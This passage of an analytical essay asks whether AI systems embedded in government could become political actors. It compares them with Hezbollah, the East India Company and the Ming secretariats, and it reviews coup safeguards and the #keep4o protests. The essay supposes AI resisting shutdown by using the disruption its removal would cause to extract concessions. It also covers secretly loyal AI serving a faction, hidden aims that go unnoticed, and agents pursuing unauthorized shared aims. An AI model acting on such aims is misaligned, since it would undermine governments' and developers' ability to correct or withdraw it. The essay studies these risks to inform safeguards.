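Forethought's main proposals would divide power among several people and organizations. No one person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through officers who each control a small group of systems, or large operations could require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

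Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control the whole force. That would not help if all the suppliers used AI from the same company to design their products, so Forethought would require several AI developers as well. It also wants independent auditors with full access to how a company trained its models, legal protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by legislators from all the major parties.

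Contracts are another possible safeguard. An AI company's terms could bar a government from using its systems for partisan purposes, and Forethought argues that a government cannot change such terms by itself. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon casts doubt on how much protection this gives, because the Pentagon responded to the company's limits by looking for other suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a state against a disloyal company, but also makes it easier for the state to avoid a company that insists on limits. Statutory rules would bind every supplier, and changing them would require a vote in the legislature.

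Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

### When does influence become loss of control?

Democracies give considerable power to bodies that voters do not elect, such as central banks and constitutional courts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that this works because elected politicians can follow what those bodies do, judge the results and take the power back. By that standard, a ministry could let an AI system draft most of its decisions and still be in control, as long as officials could still understand the system's work and manage without it.

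Rost considers an AI system far more intelligent than the people supervising it. A central bank answers to the legislature, the courts and the public, and each can catch what the others miss. If none of them could understand the AI system's reasoning, all these checks would weaken together. Another committee would not help if its members had to rely on the AI system to explain its own actions. Rost thinks good institutional design could still limit the system's tasks and help the state cope if it failed, but sees no design that would let citizens follow its reasons or challenge it on equal terms. This argument concerns a possible superintelligence with official authority, and it applies to present systems only where officials can no longer check them.

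Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is more pessimistic about legal safeguards in general. Laws set out what people ought to do and rely on punishment to enforce it, but an AI system is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Veitch concludes that autonomous AI is beginning to fall outside the distinction between legal and illegal acts, in dictatorships as well as democracies.

This conclusion goes too far, because a law can limit an AI system's power without punishing the system itself. It can punish the company that sold the system or the minister who used it without the required checks, and it can cancel a decision that nobody properly reviewed. Veitch is more convincing in arguing that AI becomes harder and harder to withdraw once it is part of a government's basic work. A court can declare a system unlawful, but officials will struggle to comply if nobody remembers how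 to do the work without it.

Of the criteria in Sienicki and Sienicki's test, the option of replacing the system is therefore the one a state could lose without noticing. Two American government agencies reportedly adopted a newer Anthropic model despite the government's order to stop using Claude.

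## How far does the comparison between Hezbollah and an AI hold?

Hezbollah has a leader, members and a chain of command, so it is usually clear who made its decisions. An AI system has no obvious equivalent to this structure. The counterpart to Hezbollah could be one model, many copies of a model working together, the company that builds the model, or a group of people who use it to take power.

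Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between Hezbollah and an AI system, so most claims about it must be inferred from separate research on each. The nearest published work is about companies. *A More Crowded Stage* (Blecua and Ollivant, 2020) lists Hezbollah, the big technology firms and the British East India Company together as non-state actors. Blecua and Ollivant thought that technology firms and some states were still helping each other, but expected that the relationship could one day reverse, with states depending on the firms for surveillance and for influence over public opinion.

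### Who would the actor be?

A single AI model is the weakest candidate for comparison with Hezbollah, whose ministers and liaison officers all worked for one leadership. Many ministries can use the same model at once, but the copy that drafts letters in one office normally has no information about the copy that checks invoices in another. The copies may share a bias, but that does not give them a common plan.

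Copies of an AI that work together resemble Hezbollah more than a single copy does. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a hack by OpenAI's agents and found that AI agents can already pursue a shared aim that nobody authorized. But a political movement also has to keep its aim over time. Hezbollah has kept its weapons and continued its fight with Israel for more than forty years, despite the deaths of most of its leaders. There is no sign that any group of AI agents has kept a political aim for even a small part of that time.

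The company is a much better match, because it has its own money, political interests and executives who set policy. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the G7 summit in 2026, where the heads of government treated them like peers, according to ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* also treats the companies as the actors, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the balance of power between the companies and the American government is unsettled.

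If the comparison is with an AI company rather than a model, however, the power would belong to the company's owners and managers, and the model would be one of their assets, as the clinics are for Hezbollah. The companies also lack some of what Hezbollah has. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies talk about the future, notes that states draw their authority from democratic legitimacy, territory and coercive power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have none of these. Hezbollah has elected deputies, districts where it directs the police, and an army.

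The closest parallel to Hezbollah would be a human faction with AI systems secretly loyal to it. It would have a leader, an aim and a hidden chain of command inside the state. The AI systems would take the place of Hezbollah's fighters and its allies in the civil service. Hezbollah spent decades winning the loyalty of the people who carry out its orders, and such a faction could skip that work.

The comparison works best for companies and factions, which consist of people with political aims, as armed movements do. No AI system is known to have such aims.

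### Can a tool be an actor?

In *The Digital Gorilla*, the Harvard researchers Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) try to set the question of aims aside. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. By their test, something is an actor if others have to organize their behaviour around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass or override it. When a bank freezes an account because its fraud-detection system flagged a payment, they say, the bank is responding to another actor's decision. They exclude markets, which also shape what people do, because a market has no identifiable body that makes decisions.

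A sceptic can answer that a tool has no policy of its own. The bank chose to buy the fraud-detection system and act on its warnings, and the bank can stop. By contrast, Hezbollah alone chose to carry out the raid of July 2006, and the cabinet learned of it afterwards.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is about function and does not require an AI system to have a mind. The law lets companies own property and face lawsuits, though nobody thinks a company has a soul. This is a good answer to the objection that only a thinking being can be an actor, but it does not address the point about policy. A company has directors who can change its course, and a government can bargain with them, as Lebanon's politicians bargained with Hezbollah's leaders at Doha. The only people in that position for a scoring system are those who built or bought it.

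The test is also rather easy to pass. Drivers organize their behaviour around a traffic light, treat its signals as decisions and cannot override it, but nobody thinks the traffic light governs the road. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list further qualities that would rule out the traffic light, such as opacity and being hard to remove, but none of these amounts to having an aim.

One of the researchers' examples shows how much such a system differs from Hezbollah. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it and used teachers' assessments instead. The researchers conclude that an AI system has only borrowed legitimacy. People accept its decisions because it seems neutral and because an institution they trust has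 adopted it, so one visible failure can make them stop accepting those decisions.

Hezbollah can repair its reputation in ways that an algorithm cannot. After the 2006 war, Nasrallah explained himself on television. A chatbot can write an apology, but nobody can hold it to a promise. "Societal actor" fairly describes how an algorithm looks to a person whose benefits it has stopped, but that does not make it a political actor of Hezbollah's kind.

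### A constituency: the protests over GPT-4o

The Century Foundation's three conditions for success (a loyal constituency, durable relations with states and a coherent ideology) come from a study of armed groups, so applying them to AI is an inference.

An AI model has already had something like a loyal constituency. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to use it for companionship as well as work. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back within days. The company permanently retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

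*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Lai also found that users who complained of having no choice tended to demand rights, which helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

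*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. Only about 2 percent of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else. The percentages are approximate because a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts.

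These users were loyal, and in August 2025 they got one of the world's most powerful AI companies to reverse a decision. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models handle users in distress, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond sensitively to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, the attachment is a safety problem even if nobody intended it.

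But the movement was small. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and Lai's from only 381. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that just 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate the attachment, because most people could not have chosen it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*.

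There is also no evidence that GPT-4o organized its supporters or could have called on them as a group, whereas Hezbollah can fill a square in Beirut by asking. OpenAI controlled every conversation between the model and its supporters. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI could therefore separate GPT-4o from its supporters by changing its software, something Israel has tried for decades to do to Hezbollah by other means.

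The protests kept GPT-4o available for six more months. People who could not manage without a system that paid their pensions or scheduled their surgeries might feel no affection for it, but they would probably protect it better than admirers protected GPT-4o.

### The state, ideology, weapons and a patron

Hezbollah's relations with states rested on bargains between leaders, each of whom had something to offer. An AI model does not make bargains, so its relations with a government consist of contracts that its developer signs. Singh and Reuel argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI companies and states can strengthen each other as well as compete for control. But a contract is easier to end than an alliance with an armed movement, as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows.

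Dependence on AI may last longer than any contract. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how an organization that adopts an AI system redesigns its procedures around it, trains its staff to work with it and buys other software that depends on it. The next system is then likely to be an improved version of the last. A ministry could replace its model every year and never return to working without one. The second condition is therefore partly met, but only for AI in general, since the ministry doesn't need to keep any particular model.

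The comparison is weaker for ideology. Training gives a model consistent preferences and assumptions, but Hezbollah's ideology also gives its followers a reason to risk their lives, and its own leaders decide when to revise it. They took 24 years to replace the Open Letter of 1985 with a new manifesto. A model's developer decides when to change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much, then reversed it. AI companies have something closer to an ideology than their models do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* describes how they make their authority over the future of technology seem natural by performing a vision of that future in public instead of arguing for it.

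An AI system has only the weapons that people connect it to. Hacking is the main exception, because it takes little more than a computer and a network. Cyberattacks can do great damage, but an AI cannot use them to hold territory, as Hezbollah held west Beirut for a week, or to protect an ally who is about to lose his post. An AI could gain that kind of power if armies automated much of their force, as in Forethought's coup scenario.

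Hezbollah's foreign patron has a clearer counterpart in the foreign companies that supply a country's AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), most countries will get their AI from abroad, and leaders at a 2026 summit in New Delhi wanted reliable access to it without the risks of dependence. Even "sovereign AI", which is meant to give a country its own capability, can rely on a foreign company. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, where start-ups in Nvidia's programme build their services on its models.

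A developer has far more control over its model than Iran has over Hezbollah. Iran can withhold money and rockets, but it cannot directly change what Hezbollah's leaders believe. On the Century Foundation's scale of autonomy, a model that its developer can retrain at will belongs near the bottom, with the proxies. It would become a hybrid actor only if it could follow a policy that its developer opposed.

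### Where the two differ most

Hezbollah had fighters and followers for more than twenty years before it had a minister, and it would keep most of its power if it left the cabinet. An AI system would start with a government role and would have little power left if the ministry switched it off.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces gained an independent source of income from gold after the state had legalized them, but they already had armed men to seize the mines with. An AI system would need income, computing power or human allies outside the government's control, and a government that knew this could watch for it. The difference in starting point therefore matters, but an AI could overcome it.

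Removing Hezbollah's allies from office has been dangerous because the movement might respond with violence. An AI system is protected instead by the disruption that removing it would cause, such as unpaid pensions and a backlog of permits. A minister who expects the benefits system to collapse may be as cautious as one who expects gunmen in the streets. Hezbollah also benefits from this kind of caution, because many families rely on its clinics and loans.

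Yet Hezbollah can choose when to use violence and can offer restraint in return for concessions, which is how it got its cabinet veto in 2008. Removing an AI system causes disruption without anyone threatening it, and the system could use that disruption to win concessions only if it had aims of its own. It could then threaten to refuse to work, for example. A government can also reduce the disruption in advance by keeping trained staff and a second supplier.

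The greatest difference is that a developer can retrain or withdraw a model. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT after announcing the decision on its website. Israel killed Nasrallah and many of his commanders, but Hezbollah replaced them.

This power has limits. OpenAI did not remove the model everywhere, and Wu notes that software developers could still use an unchanged version from November 2024. The government that depends on a model is usually not its developer, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model it has already delivered to the Pentagon. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Retraining also helps only with faults the developer has noticed, and the developer might not notice a hidden aim.

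These limits matter most for future systems. No known AI system has resisted its developer long enough to hold power in a state. Developers can retrain an AI system, whereas governments have no equivalent way to disarm Hezbollah. For now this difference outweighs all the similarities, but it depends on somebody being able and willing to switch the system off.

### Palace secretaries

Niu's published comparison with the imperial Chinese court explains an AI system in a government office better than the comparison with Hezbollah does. The Ming secretaries who drafted the emperor's replies did not need fighters, voters or a foreign patron. Niu adds that today's officials often submit to AI willingly because it seems efficient and scientific. The Lebanese state, by contrast, accepted Hezbollah's weapons partly out of fear.

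The comparison with a royal court is less helpful in other ways, because the court's secretaries and chancellors were people who could have ambitions, and no outside supplier could retrain them. The comparison also doesn't account for thousands of strangers protesting on a model's behalf, or for a country whose secretariat is an AI owned by a company on another continent.

### A company with its own army

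The British East India Company fits that last situation better. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI companies are repeating its path from trade to government. It says they supply models to countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse them, and that this dependence lets the companies set norms. Its proposed remedies include fairer access to computing power, mandatory openness about how models behave, and a guaranteed right to change supplier. Common Dreams reports that the historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the Company, has also warned that American technology firms are gathering similar unchecked power.

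Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, describe such companies as hybrids, run for profit but chartered to make war, make peace and govern. The East India Company received its first charter in 1600, the right to raise its own forces in 1661 and the right to mint money in 1677. It conquered Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there from about ten million people, twice the population of England.

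With that grant, the Company became the Mughal diwan, or revenue minister, according to a passage from Philip Stern's history on the website Book Excerptise. It had already put a local ruler, Mir Jafar, back on the throne while keeping actual control. The Company therefore had a post in its host state, public revenue, its own army and a foreign power behind it. It resembled Hezbollah more closely than any AI model does, though this is an inference, since the published comparisons concern technology firms.

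The Company also came to see its own authority differently. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, studied the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. They treated the Company's powers as a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament until the conquest of Bengal, after which they increasingly claimed those powers as the Company's own right. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over some twenty million people and had an army of fifty thousand. Hezbollah's case for keeping its weapons changed in a similar way. It first claimed an exception under the Taif Agreement and later a permanent role in defending Lebanon.

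Parliament found it hard to take this authority back. In 1773, when the Company needed a bailout of £1.5 million, Parliament resolved that its military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors said they would refuse the money on such terms, and the government let them keep control of most appointments in India. An act of 1784 created a board to supervise the Company and forbade it to pursue conquest, but its governors-general went on fighting wars. The Company administered India until 1858.

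AI companies do not have armies, and Srivastava's account suggests that this matters a great deal. The Company's directors came to see themselves as sovereign largely through wars and the peace talks that followed, in which they had to state what they owned and by what right. A company that only sells software may never face those questions. Its home government can also regulate it much more easily, because its offices and data centres are not five months away by ship, as the Company's operations were.

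The table matches each feature of AI in government with the comparison that best explains it. The matches are inferences, except for Niu's comparison with the court and the published comparisons with the Company.

| Feature | Best comparison | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through selecting and drafting documents | Palace secretariat | The secretaries could have ambitions of their own |
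| An office before any followers | Palace secretariat | GPT-4o had followers without any office |
| Dependence on a private supplier abroad | East India Company | AI companies have no army or territory |
| Claims to authority that grow with success | East India Company | The Company's claims grew mainly through war |
| Public loyalty that makes removal harder | Hezbollah | No model has organized its supporters |
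| A hidden chain of command inside the state | Hezbollah | It requires a human faction or an AI with lasting aims |

Hezbollah is the most useful of the three cases for studying how a group can use elections, coalition partners and veto rules to protect its position. Neither the Ming secretaries nor the East India Company had to win votes in the countries they helped to govern. An AI system cannot stand for election, but a company or faction that controlled one could back candidates who promised to keep the system in place.
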